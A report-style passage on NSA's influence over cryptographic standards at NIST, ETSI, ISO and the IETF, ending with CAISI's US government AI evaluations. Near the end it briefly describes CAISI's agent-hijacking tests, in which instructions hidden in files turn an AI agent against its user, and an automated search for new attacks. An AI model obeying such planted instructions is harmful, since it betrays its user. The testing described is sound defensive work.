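The two kinds of secrecy were not equally justified, however. NSA could not have explained the DES tables without revealing a powerful attack, so the bureau had to choose between unexplained help and no help. A public procedure for generating primes or curve points reveals nothing secret, so NIST had no comparable reason to accept unexplained constants of that kind, however good NSA's record was.

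## Did open competitions and the 2014 reforms make NIST less dependent?

Open competitions made NIST much less dependent on NSA for designs and for judging whether a design is sound. The reforms that followed the Dual EC affair achieved less. They let outsiders see more of how NIST writes standards, but NSA could still advise NIST in private, and some of that advice became public only after a lawsuit.

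### Why NIST held a contest

By the mid-1990s DES was becoming too weak and few customers wanted the Clipper chip. Miles Smid led NIST's search for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). He recalled in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that Clipper had shown that people were unlikely to accept an algorithm that the government had designed, evaluated and proposed by itself.

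NIST also could not design a cipher itself, because it had only a small group of cryptographers and no money to pay outside researchers. Smid thought that even with money, the contract would probably have gone to a single company. In a contest, NIST could offer the winner the honour of having their cipher become a government standard, and get the analysis for free.

NIST consulted NSA first. Smid wrote that NSA's comments "carried a great deal of weight" and that one early worry was that the agency might object to the whole effort, though it did not. The law gave NSA no veto, so the worry suggests that NIST still did not feel free to proceed against the agency's wishes.

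### How a competition moves the checking to outsiders

NIST writes the requirements and the selection criteria, and anyone in the world may submit a design. Cryptographers then try to break the candidates, and the entrants have a strong reason to attack their rivals' designs. After each stage, NIST drops the weaker designs so that researchers can concentrate on the rest, and it publishes its reasons. About five designs usually reach the last stage.

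This helps NIST check designs without employing everyone who checks them. It also gives NIST alternatives, so it can reject any one design and still have a standard to publish.

NIST issued its formal call for AES candidates in September 1997 and had accepted 15 from 12 countries by August 1998 (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). A group that included several rival designers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta, during the conference where the company presented it.

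The five finalists were harder to break. Each scrambles its data by repeating a step, called a round, many times. Cryptographers usually attack versions with fewer rounds first, and the rounds they cannot break are the cipher's safety margin. By 2000 the best published attack on Rijndael with a 128-bit key broke seven of its ten rounds, and even that required the attacker to collect almost every possible encrypted block. The best attack on Serpent, another finalist, broke nine of 32 rounds.

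Serpent therefore seemed to have the larger margin, but NIST chose Rijndael. In a presentation on the decision, NIST said that all five finalists appeared secure enough and that Rijndael had the best combination of security, speed and flexibility. The public attacks had narrowed the field, but NIST's staff still had to use their judgement to choose among the finalists.

Rijndael's designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, were Belgian, so the US government adopted a foreign cipher for its own data. They also explained their design openly, for instance in *Rijndael* (2001), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. IBM's designers had taken twenty years to explain the design of DES openly.

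As an adviser, NSA simulated how the AES finalists would perform in hardware, and NIST published the results in May 2000, months before it chose a winner. Nechvatal and colleagues describe six case studies of hardware performance, so NIST did not have to take NSA's figures on trust.

In 2003 NSA approved AES for classified information, with longer keys for Top Secret. This is more reassuring than NSA's use of its own designs, because NSA did not design AES or choose its constants. To be able to break AES secretly, NSA would need to have found a flaw that everyone else had missed, and approving the cipher would put American secrets at risk if anyone else found that flaw.

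### SHA-3 and a change after the contest

NIST used the same method for SHA-3 from 2007 and chose Keccak in 2012. The trouble began when NIST tried to adjust the winner.

Keccak has a setting, the capacity, which trades speed for security. With a capacity of *c* bits, an attacker needs at most about 2^(c/2) steps. The designers submitted a capacity of 512 bits for the version with a 256-bit fingerprint, so finding a file to match a given fingerprint would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries. In 2013 NIST proposed to halve the capacity, which would have made the function faster and cut the number of tries to about 2¹²⁸.

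NIST had a reasonable argument for the change. Finding any two files with the same fingerprint takes only about 2¹²⁸ tries in any 256-bit hash function, which is already far beyond any computer. Keccak's designers supported the change. But the first reports on Dual EC appeared within weeks, and many cryptographers objected to NIST lowering a security level after the contest was over. NIST restored the original capacity before the end of the year, giving up some speed because too few people trusted its technical judgment.

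### What the reviewers asked for in 2014

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology wanted NIST to hold more competitions, be free to reject NSA's advice, hire more cryptographers and work more openly. Vint Cerf wrote that NIST could not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto by the National Security Agency".

Felten thought the 1989 memorandum might have amounted to a veto, because it froze any disputed project. He found the 2010 version more consistent with the law. Under the clause he quoted, the joint working group still reviews NIST's techniques before the public sees them, but a dispute no longer stops work.

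Lipner suggested that if NSA had evaluated a standard and classified the results, NIST could consider them but should also publish an unclassified evaluation that reached consistent results. Outsiders could then have checked the published evaluation without NSA's methods being exposed.

In October 2014, *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (Romine, 2014) listed NIST's first steps in response to the recommendations, including three additions to the cryptography group. NIST replied to the recommendations point by point in February 2015 and published its final procedures, IR 7977, in March 2016.

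| Recommendation | What NIST did | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| More cryptographers | Added $6 million for cryptography and related work; named one hire, one guest researcher and one faculty appointment | The names, but not whether the group has enough expertise |
| Open competitions | Promised to consider one where experts do not agree on the best approach | Yes |
| NSA without a veto | Reserved the final decision for itself; began to review the memorandum | The wording, but not what happens in meetings |
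| Attribution | Promised to acknowledge NSA's significant contributions and to name it as a designer | Only the contributions NIST discloses |
| Published comments | Promised to post and answer comments on drafts, within legal limits | Yes, for the formal comment period |
| No unexplained constants | Required new algorithms to come with an account of where their constants originated | Yes, if others can regenerate them |
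| New elliptic curves | Held a workshop in 2015; approved curves from outside government in 2023 and kept NSA's main ones | Yes |

The rule on constants is probably the most useful reform, because it would have exposed the problem with Dual EC. NIST also agreed to publish the evaluations it receives unless the law prevents it. When NSA's evaluation is classified, this commitment falls short of Lipner's proposal.

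The staffing promise is harder to assess because NIST set no target in its response, though Rivest had suggested 40 cryptographers. NIST's recent staff losses may also have undone some of the gains.

NIST's commitment to attribute NSA's contributions has a significant gap. Its 2014 pledge covered all of them, but IR 7977 covers only those that "significantly affect" a standard or guideline, and NIST decides which ones do. NIST will also acknowledge comments NSA makes at the monthly meetings, but it promises to post only those that arrive during the public comment period.

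NIST also created an appeals procedure, but an appeal can only allege that NIST broke its own process, not that it made a technical mistake.

IR 7977 commits NIST to reviewing the document every five years, so the first review was due in 2021. In May 2026, its web page, NIST (2016), still listed only the original version. NIST may have reviewed the document and found nothing to change, but it did not record a review there.

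Access Now complained that the reviewers had not called for complete independence from NSA. It also doubted that in-house experts would spot every weakness the agency might try to plant. That doubt is justified, but it supports more outside checking. Cutting off all contact would also have deprived NIST of advice like the repair to SHA.

### Post-quantum cryptography as a test

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In December 2016, NIST called for replacements that such a machine could not break. This was its first big selection process after the reforms, and it worked much like the earlier competitions.

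Outside researchers did much of the checking. NIST accepted 69 candidates, and they broke or found weaknesses in many of them. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a Belgian cryptographer, used a laptop to recover a secret key in a weekend for the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures. That July NIST kept a scheme called SIKE for further study. Within a month, two researchers in Leuven had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

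Both cases are good evidence that the process works, since neither scheme became a standard. They are also a warning, because both had survived more than four years of public study.

NIST's first choices were Kyber, for agreeing on secret keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+, for signatures. *The NSA, NIST and Crypto in Court* (2023) points out that all but SPHINCS+ rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST published standards based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ in August 2024. In March 2025 it also selected HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup in case someone breaks Kyber.

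### NSA's part, and the records Bernstein obtained

Daniel Bernstein, a critic of Dual EC, requested NIST's records under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2022. His request, *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, began with NSA's history of influencing standards. He sued that August, and the government began releasing documents in September. He filed a second request in January 2023, *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (MuckRock), which argued that anything less than the full records could miss evidence of an attack.

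Bernstein has an interest in the outcome. He helped design NTRU Prime, which lost to Kyber, though he also worked on SPHINCS+, which NIST chose. His summary of the records, *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, is an argument against NIST as well as a guide to the documents. It makes four main claims about NSA:

- NIST's post-quantum team had more members from NSA than from NIST, and he names 11 of them.
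- The two agencies met often, with two meetings planned for January 2016 alone, before NIST had issued its call.
- In February 2018 NSA sent NIST a document that praised lattices as well studied.
- Morgan Stern of NSA supplied a sentence that NIST used, almost unchanged, to explain why it preferred Kyber to a similar design called NewHope.

The first claim may be less serious than it sounds, because a team list does not show who made the decisions. The meetings are also less surprising than Bernstein suggests, since the law required consultation and NIST had publicly said it met NSA every month. Many academics shared NSA's favourable view of lattices, so NIST could have reached the same view without NSA's help.

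The sentence about NewHope matters more. In 2020 NIST said that NSA's involvement was to review its report and that NSA gave only minor editorial feedback. But Stern wrote that NewHope's security was never better than Kyber's, which is a technical reason for rejecting NewHope. Bernstein says this argument is mathematically wrong and makes up half of NIST's official explanation.

Dropping NewHope probably did little harm, because the two designs were closely related and NIST gave other reasons. Anyone could also read the argument and challenge it. But readers couldn't know that the argument came from NSA, so they had no particular reason to examine that sentence first.

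NIST may not have broken its attribution rule, because the rule covers standards and guidelines, and NIST explains its choices between candidates in separate status reports. NSA can therefore help decide which design becomes a standard without appearing in the standard's acknowledgements.

Bernstein also quotes an internal document in which NIST described the post-Snowden review as managing "PR and Reputational issues". He takes this as proof that security was not NIST's goal. But the same passage lists substantive work, including "re-setting MOUs and interactions with the NSA". This suggests that NIST revised its memorandum with NSA, or at least believed it had. The passage gives no terms or date.

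### How secure is Kyber-512?

The best-known dispute concerns Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber. NIST wanted even its lowest security level to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. Some estimates put the difficulty of the best known attack slightly below that threshold, but they ignored the demands of using memory. The attack needs an enormous amount of memory, and fetching data from it takes a lot of time and energy.

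Ray Perlner of NIST argued on the project's public mailing list that memory added about 40 bits of security, which would make the attack about a trillion times harder. He cited the NTRU Prime submission for the figure. Bernstein (2023) replied that the figure was implausible and that the submission did not say this.

In a 2023 post on his blog, cr.yp.to, Bernstein accused NIST of multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added. As an invented example, suppose each step of an attack takes 1,000 units of calculation and a million units of memory access. Each step then takes 1,001,000 units in total, but multiplying the two numbers gives a billion, about a thousand times too much.

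Bernstein told New Scientist that NIST was hiding the extent of the NSA's involvement and that its errors might be deliberate (Slashdot, *Mathematician Warns US Spies May Be Weakening Next-Gen Encryption*). NIST denied this. Dustin Moody, who led the project, said the security estimate was not scientifically certain and that intelligent people could disagree about it.

John Mattsson, another cryptographer, later wrote that most participants on NIST's mailing list agreed with the agency. He thought Bernstein's personal attacks on NIST's team were the only thing anyone should withdraw. Bernstein answered that the claim about a majority was wrong and irrelevant, and that a 2024 paper had refuted both NIST's calculations and its conclusions.

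Bernstein is right that a vote can't settle whether a calculation is correct. But nobody has published an attack that comes close to breaking Kyber-512 in practice, so the dispute is over the size of its safety margin. Users can also avoid the problem by choosing a larger version. Mattsson pointed out that Kyber-768 combined with an older method was becoming the usual choice for web traffic. NSA requires the largest version, Kyber-1024, for national security systems, so its own use of Kyber isn't much evidence about whether Kyber-512 is safe.

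NIST's position in this dispute is very different from its position with Dual EC, because Kyber's designers published their reasons and anyone who doubts NIST's estimate can calculate another. Although the disagreement is bitter, neither side needs NSA to settle it.

### Costs and limits

| Competition | Candidates accepted | Formal call | First standard | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 | September 1997 | November 2001 | 4 years 2 months |
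| SHA-3 | 51 | November 2007 | August 2015 | 7 years 9 months |
| Post-quantum | 69 | December 2016 | August 2024 | 7 years 8 months |

NIST acknowledges in IR 7977 that competitions take a lot of time and work. They suit basic components that many people will use for decades, but NIST could hardly run one for every guideline.

Open competitions also depend on people NIST does not pay. Academics get publications from breaking a well-known candidate, but they get less credit for confirming that a dull one is sound. With 69 candidates, even willing reviewers had to choose which ones to study. NIST's own staff were stretched too, and Bernstein says the records suggest that NIST often left a submission to one person, who summarised it in slides for the rest of the team.

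A competition also leaves important decisions to the organiser. NIST writes the criteria, compares the remaining candidates and sets the final parameters, and NSA can advise privately on each step. The public can check a finalist's mathematics but may not know whose advice decided the outcome.

The success of AES did not change how NIST worked on other standards either. Elaine Barker helped write the 2000 report that explained the choice of Rijndael for AES. Six years later she was a listed author of the standard that contained Dual EC, which had never been through a competition.

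Similarly, the post-quantum process produced Kyber but did not settle whether internet protocols should use it alone or together with an older method. IETF participants are still arguing about that.

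## Do European and international standards bodies depend on agencies in the same way?

ETSI published phone and radio standards that used secret ciphers from a small group of experts, and some of the ciphers were far weaker than their key lengths suggested. ISO and the IETF let many more people object. In 2018 ISO delegates rejected two NSA ciphers, and since 2025 IETF participants have been arguing over a document that fits NSA's purchasing rules.

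| Body | How an agency's content can get in | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Through a small expert group that writes algorithms in secret | The committee that ordered the algorithm, if it knows what it is getting |
| ISO | Through a national delegation | Other countries' delegations, by voting |
| IETF | Through anyone who joins a mailing list | Working-group chairs, who judge the strength of objections, and a steering group |

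### Secret ciphers for phones and police radios

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile phone system, encrypts calls between the phone and the mast. European telephone administrations started developing GSM in the 1980s, and ETSI took it over in 1989. Most Western countries used the first GSM cipher, A5/1, while a weaker one, A5/2, was for export to other countries. The designers kept both secret. Outsiders eventually reverse-engineered them from a handset, and attacks quickly followed, according to *Securing Speech in GSM Networks using DES with Random Permutation and Inversion* (2012).

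A5/1 and A5/2 both have a nominal 64-bit key. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017) puts the effective length at 40 bits for A5/2 and 54 bits for A5/1 as many operators used it. A5/1 lost those ten bits in key generation, not through the design of the cipher. *Eavesdropping on GSM* (2011) explains that the program that generated the keys set the last ten bits to zero, which made a search 1,024 times shorter. A personal computer could break A5/2 in less than a second.

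Engineers who had worked on GSM told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that British delegates had pressed for a shorter key than others wanted. Their account relies on memories about thirty years old, and the role of intelligence agencies in the request is an inference. The choice of key length still matters because GSM connects smart meters and GPS trackers, and *A5/1 is in the Air* (2025) warns that an attacker can force newer phones back onto GSM.

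There is much better evidence of a deliberate weakness in GEA-1, a cipher that encrypted internet traffic on GPRS, the data service added to GSM. ETSI's expert group designed it in the late 1990s. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) was the first public analysis of the cipher, and showed that its 64-bit key gave about 40 bits of security.

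GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and combines their output into a stream that scrambles the data. The first and third registers hold 64 bits between them, but the way the key is loaded limits them to 2⁴⁰ of the 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. An attacker can tabulate the second register's output from each of its 2³² starting states, then try the 2⁴⁰ possibilities for the other two until a combination matches the real stream. This takes about 17 million times less work than trying every 64-bit key, and needs only 65 bits of known stream and 44.5 GiB of memory.

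Beierle and colleagues considered this interaction between the registers and the key "highly unlikely to occur by chance" and concluded that the designers had hidden it on purpose. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, wrote slightly more cautiously that it was "presumably" deliberate. The successor, GEA-2, has no such pattern, but an attacker who knows 1,600 bytes of the stream can still break it in about 2⁴⁵ steps. After the researchers reported this, ETSI decided that new phones should no longer support GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

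ETSI said export rules had limited GEA-1's strength. This is plausible, since 40 bits was the usual limit for mass-market encryption exported from the United States for much of the 1990s.

### TEA1 and the export explanation

ETSI gave the same explanation for TEA1, a cipher in its TETRA radio standard. Police forces, railways and power companies use TETRA, which ETSI adopted in 1995 with secret cryptography. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that TETRA serves critical infrastructure in more than 100 countries. Among the standard's original ciphers, TEA2 was for European emergency services, TEA3 was for similar users elsewhere, and TEA1 was generally for commercial users.

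*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) is the first detailed public analysis of TETRA. The three researchers, from the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, recovered the secret algorithms from a radio. They found that TEA1 takes an 80-bit key and immediately compresses it to 32 bits, which cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of 281 trillion, to about 4.3 billion. An ordinary computer can search that many within minutes.

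Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" and said that export regulations determine the strength of the encryption. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that government authorities had given some help with the design, but he did not name them. He also said that his committee had not known about the shortened key until the expert group delivered the finished algorithm.

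So the standards committee could not check TEA1 while the expert group was writing it, and it had no alternative design. NIST was in a better position with Dual EC, because its staff could see the mathematics and had three other generators.

Export rules can explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why ETSI let customers think it was strong. Export versions of web browsers in the 1990s openly used 40-bit keys, and a customer who knew that could buy extra protection or keep sensitive traffic off them. A power company that thought it had 80 bits of security had no reason to do either. ETSI could have described TEA1 as a 32-bit cipher and still complied with the same rules. There is no public evidence of whether an agency, a manufacturer or the experts themselves chose not to.

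In August 2023, Midnight Blue published its own version of ETSI's TETRA radio ciphers. That November, ETSI announced that it would release the ciphers itself, both old and new. Anyone can now check them, but this took 28 years and required outsiders to reverse-engineer the original ones.

### How ISO turned down Simon and Speck

NSA's researchers began work in 2011 on two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for cheap devices with little computing power, and published both in 2013. In a paper for ISO's cryptography group, NSA explained that the US national body proposed the ciphers in autumn 2014 so that the Defense Department could buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

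These ciphers are simple enough for anybody to read. Speck splits a block of data into two halves and repeats a few operations that take little computation. It rotates the bits of one half, adds the other half, mixes in part of the key, then rotates the second half and combines it with the first. But *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, an article from the Berlin business school ESMT, points out that NSA published no security analysis or design criteria. An academic conference would have rejected a new cipher on those grounds.

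Delegates wanted to know, for instance, how NSA had chosen the matrices in Simon's key schedule, which expands the key into a separate key for each round of the cipher. Tech Monitor reported claims that NSA refused to answer. Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, say that NSA released a design rationale in 2017, but only after strong opposition, and that many questions remained open. As the paper's title suggests, the opponents remembered that ISO had adopted Dual EC.

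The argument lasted about three and a half years. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel were among those resisting. By then NSA had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. The concession was significant because the smallest version of each cipher had only a 64-bit key, but it did not resolve the question about the design. At a meeting in China in April 2018, the delegates rejected the remaining versions.

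There is a good case that they rejected two sound ciphers. NSA told ISO that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them, and it had certified the largest versions for its own national security systems. Neal Ziring of NSA said the ciphers had been through years of analysis inside the agency and by academics worldwide, according to a page at East Carolina University. Nobody has published an attack that breaks the full versions. The ciphers also use so few operations that it is hard to see where a designer could hide a trapdoor, whereas Dual EC had two large constants that could conceal a secret number.

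The objectors did not need to prove that a trapdoor existed. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, said, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." He added that the Russians and Chinese were more cooperative about such concerns. NIST's staff wished they had applied a similar test to Dual EC, and the test is fair to the NSA because an honest designer can pass it. ISO also had alternatives, which the National Bureau of Standards lacked when it adopted DES. It could use two other lightweight ciphers, PRESENT from a French company and CLEFIA from a Japanese one, so it lost little by waiting for an explanation.

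The refusal applied to only part of ISO. In November 2018, seven months after the vote, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the small chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* described these standards as especially important to the tag industry. They came from a different committee, so an agency refused by one ISO committee could still succeed in another.

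### ML-KEM alone or with a second lock

The IETF has no national delegations and does not hold binding votes. The chairs of a working group decide whether its mailing list has reached "rough consensus", which means the group has considered the objections and most people are content. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up largely of area directors who supervise the working groups, then decides whether to publish the document.

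The current dispute is over a document that describes how to use ML-KEM, NIST's standardised version of Kyber, in TLS on its own rather than in a hybrid. In a hybrid, two computers agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older elliptic-curve method, then derive their encryption keys from both. Someone who records the connection has to break both methods to read it.

Supporters of the hybrid say that adding an elliptic-curve method to ML-KEM takes little extra data or time. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) puts the addition at 32 bytes and less than a thousandth of a second. That is less than 3% of the 1,184-byte public key in the middle-sized version of ML-KEM. A hybrid has also proved useful before. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic together with an elliptic-curve method, which still protected those connections when SIKE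 was broken three years later.

The case for ML-KEM alone is mostly about simplicity. Slides for an IETF meeting in Madrid, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, offered a "clean key agreement" without the logic needed to combine two methods. A large quantum computer would also make the elliptic-curve half of a combined method useless, and everyone would then have to remove it. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued more modestly that the document would be informational and carry no recommendation, so it would only specify a consistent way to use ML-KEM alone for people who had already chosen it.

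The working group has found it hard to agree:

| Date | What happened to the ML-KEM-only document |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The chairs ask whether to adopt it and declare after two weeks that the group has agreed |
| December 2025 | A first call for final comments ends without consensus to publish |
| April 2026 | The chairs declare consensus, and opponents complain |
| July 2026 | After a third call, the chairs declare rough consensus, and the IESG invites comments until 13 August |
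| September 2026 | The working copy is still a draft |

### Bernstein's complaints

Daniel Bernstein appealed against the adoption soon after the chairs announced it. He said the chairs had declared a consensus that did not exist, and that the responsible area directors had ignored his complaint or refused to consider its substance. In one appeal, he also objected that the directors had not stepped aside despite conflicts of interest he had pointed out. One of the two security directors came from NSA, but the only replies Bernstein received were from the other, Paul Wouters, who worked for a software company.

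The IESG later asked for a fresh evaluation of the adoption call, and the IETF official who carried it out agreed with the chairs. An objection posted on Bernstein's website in April 2026, cr.yp.to (2026), quotes Wouters's sarcastic reply that perhaps more than thirty participants and both of the IETF's leading boards "are all corrupt and only djb [Bernstein] is right". The objection says Wouters overstated the support and understated the opposition.

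The chairs did take account of critics, since they found no consensus in the first call and changed the text after the third, but they explained their final count poorly. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, answered that no fixed threshold defines rough consensus and that they would not release a more detailed analysis. Ivezic, a consultant, thought the chairs could defend the outcome but not their refusal to show how they reached it. That seems right, because even if chairs may use judgement, the people who must accept the result need to know whose views were counted.

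Headcounts are a poor guide when anyone can join. On a public cryptography mailing list, one participant in the thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) complained of "room packing" and admitted to taking part in it.

One of the late changes affected m, a random value that a computer generates to send a secret with ML-KEM and that the recipient recovers. Kyber's designers had hashed this value before using it, but NIST removed that step because its standard already requires an approved random number generator. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that the recipient therefore sees the generator's raw output, which is what an attacker on Dual EC needed. The new draft warns about this and cites Checkoway and colleagues' work on attacking Dual EC.

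### Buying power and attendance

NSA can influence the IETF through its requirements for national security systems, without having to win an argument there. It requires those systems to use ML-KEM-1024 at every level of classification, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Any company that wants to sell products for those systems has to support ML-KEM-1024, and it needs a common specification so that its products work with everyone else's. Its engineers can then back that specification at the IETF for commercial reasons, even if they have no opinion about NSA.

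Bernstein has written a long series of posts about this, most recently *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026). In the first, he asked whether an attacker can "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography". The evidence here is mixed. ML-KEM alone is weaker than a hybrid only if ML-KEM fails, and nobody has shown that NSA expects it to. NSA's advisory of December 2026 pointed organisations towards hybrid methods in TLS, which it probably would not have done if it were determined to get rid of them. Three other standards groups, for mobile networks and wi-fi, also wanted stable IETF text to refer to.

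Even a refusal by the IETF would achieve less than ISO's did, because products that use ML-KEM alone already exist and the identifying numbers they need are in the public registry. The IETF can still choose what to endorse, and it has put the hybrid on its standards track while giving the ML-KEM-only version no recommendation. Tanja Lange, one of Bernstein's co-authors on the history of Dual EC, objected that readers would treat any published IETF document as an endorsement.

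New research has since somewhat strengthened the argument for the hybrid. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem ML-KEM uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM one of the strongest algorithms available, but it said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A group of cryptographers who reviewed the work encouraged people to use hybrids.

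Agencies can also spend more time on a dispute than their critics can. ISO delegates debated Simon and Speck for three and a half years, and the ML-KEM dispute at the IETF has gone through three calls for comments and several appeals. An agency can pay employees to attend throughout, while an academic who objects has to fit the work around other commitments. ISO's delegates held out partly because several governments sent experts who had no reason to defer to the US government. Critics at the IETF have no such backing, and they depend on chairs who may decide that an objection has already had enough discussion.

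Agencies can also change civilian practice without going through a standards body. When NSA advised an "immediate transition" to post-quantum cryptography because of recent discoveries, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up its plans although nobody had told it what the discoveries were and it could not check the warning. But its main response was to keep preferring a hybrid whose design is public. For websites that do not support the hybrid, it moved P-384, one of the elliptic curves that NSA generated from unexplained seeds, to the top of the list, ahead of the independently designed X25519.

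## Who supplies the technical content of US government AI evaluations?

CAISI, the civilian AI centre at NIST, builds many of its own tests and has published some of them. But Executive Order 14409 created a separate, classified benchmark of hacking ability, and NSA's director decides how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST can advise on the benchmark.

### A small centre with no law of its own

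The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under a presidential order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it new tasks. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it was to make agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help companies develop voluntary standards. Lutnick also expected it to work closely with the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

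By October 2026, officials were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The executive branch made all these decisions and can reverse them without Congress. NIST's role in federal computer security is harder to undo because Congress assigned it by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) named a bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment and a discussion draft that would set out security testing for the most advanced ones. The research service did not suggest that either would give CAISI a permanent legal basis.

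CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). That is less than NIST's Computer Security Division had in 2004, even before adjusting for inflation. The article calls the centre "tiny" but gives no head count. In early 2025, nearly all its staff were on probation and therefore easy to dismiss, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the centre had far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the big technology companies (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

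CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, within days of his arrival. Chris Fall was director by early May, but AP reported that the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

### Agreements with five developers

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

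Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The public version may refuse to write attack code, so testing it would mostly measure how often it refuses rather than what it could do. NIST (2026) said in slides for the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that some partners also waive their terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the safeguards, and that CAISI shares its results with them confidentially.

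This access is valuable, but outsiders gain little from it directly. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements neither provided for public transparency about the testing nor covered every leading developer. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, although Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead the unclassified work.

### Who writes the tests?

CAISI writes some tests that don't obviously need a security agency's help. It runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and has published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

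CAISI's work on agent hijacking is a good example of technical content that outsiders can check. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a file it will read, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. To test this, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. CAISI then measured how often these attacks succeeded and released an improved version of the testing code.

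CAISI also built a system that searches for new attacks automatically by trying many attacks, varying the most successful ones and repeating the process. NIST warned in its slides that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

Private companies and universities also supply tests. Scale AI, for instance, developed 600 chemistry questions with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, October 2026).

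For national security risks, CAISI turns to other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed the first members:

- the Defense Department, including NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
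- Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks
- the National Institutes of Health

More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The members jointly develop new benchmarks and assess risks, and they try to make models do dangerous things under controlled conditions.

NIST has described only the members and the subjects, not which agency supplies which test items. NSA, for example, may have written part of CAISI's cyber tests or only commented on them. The agencies' ordinary work suggests how they divide the task, since NSA knows most about hacking, the Energy Department about nuclear weapons and the National Institutes of Health about biology.

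CAISI probably depends most heavily on others for nuclear-related AI tests, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and NIST does not design weapons. CAISI chairs the taskforce, so it can set the agenda and ask for explanations, but it still needs someone who can tell whether those explanations are right.

TRAINS also passes its findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". For NSA, this could include both cybersecurity and signals intelligence, because a test of how well a model finds software flaws is useful to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

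### What section 3 of the order says

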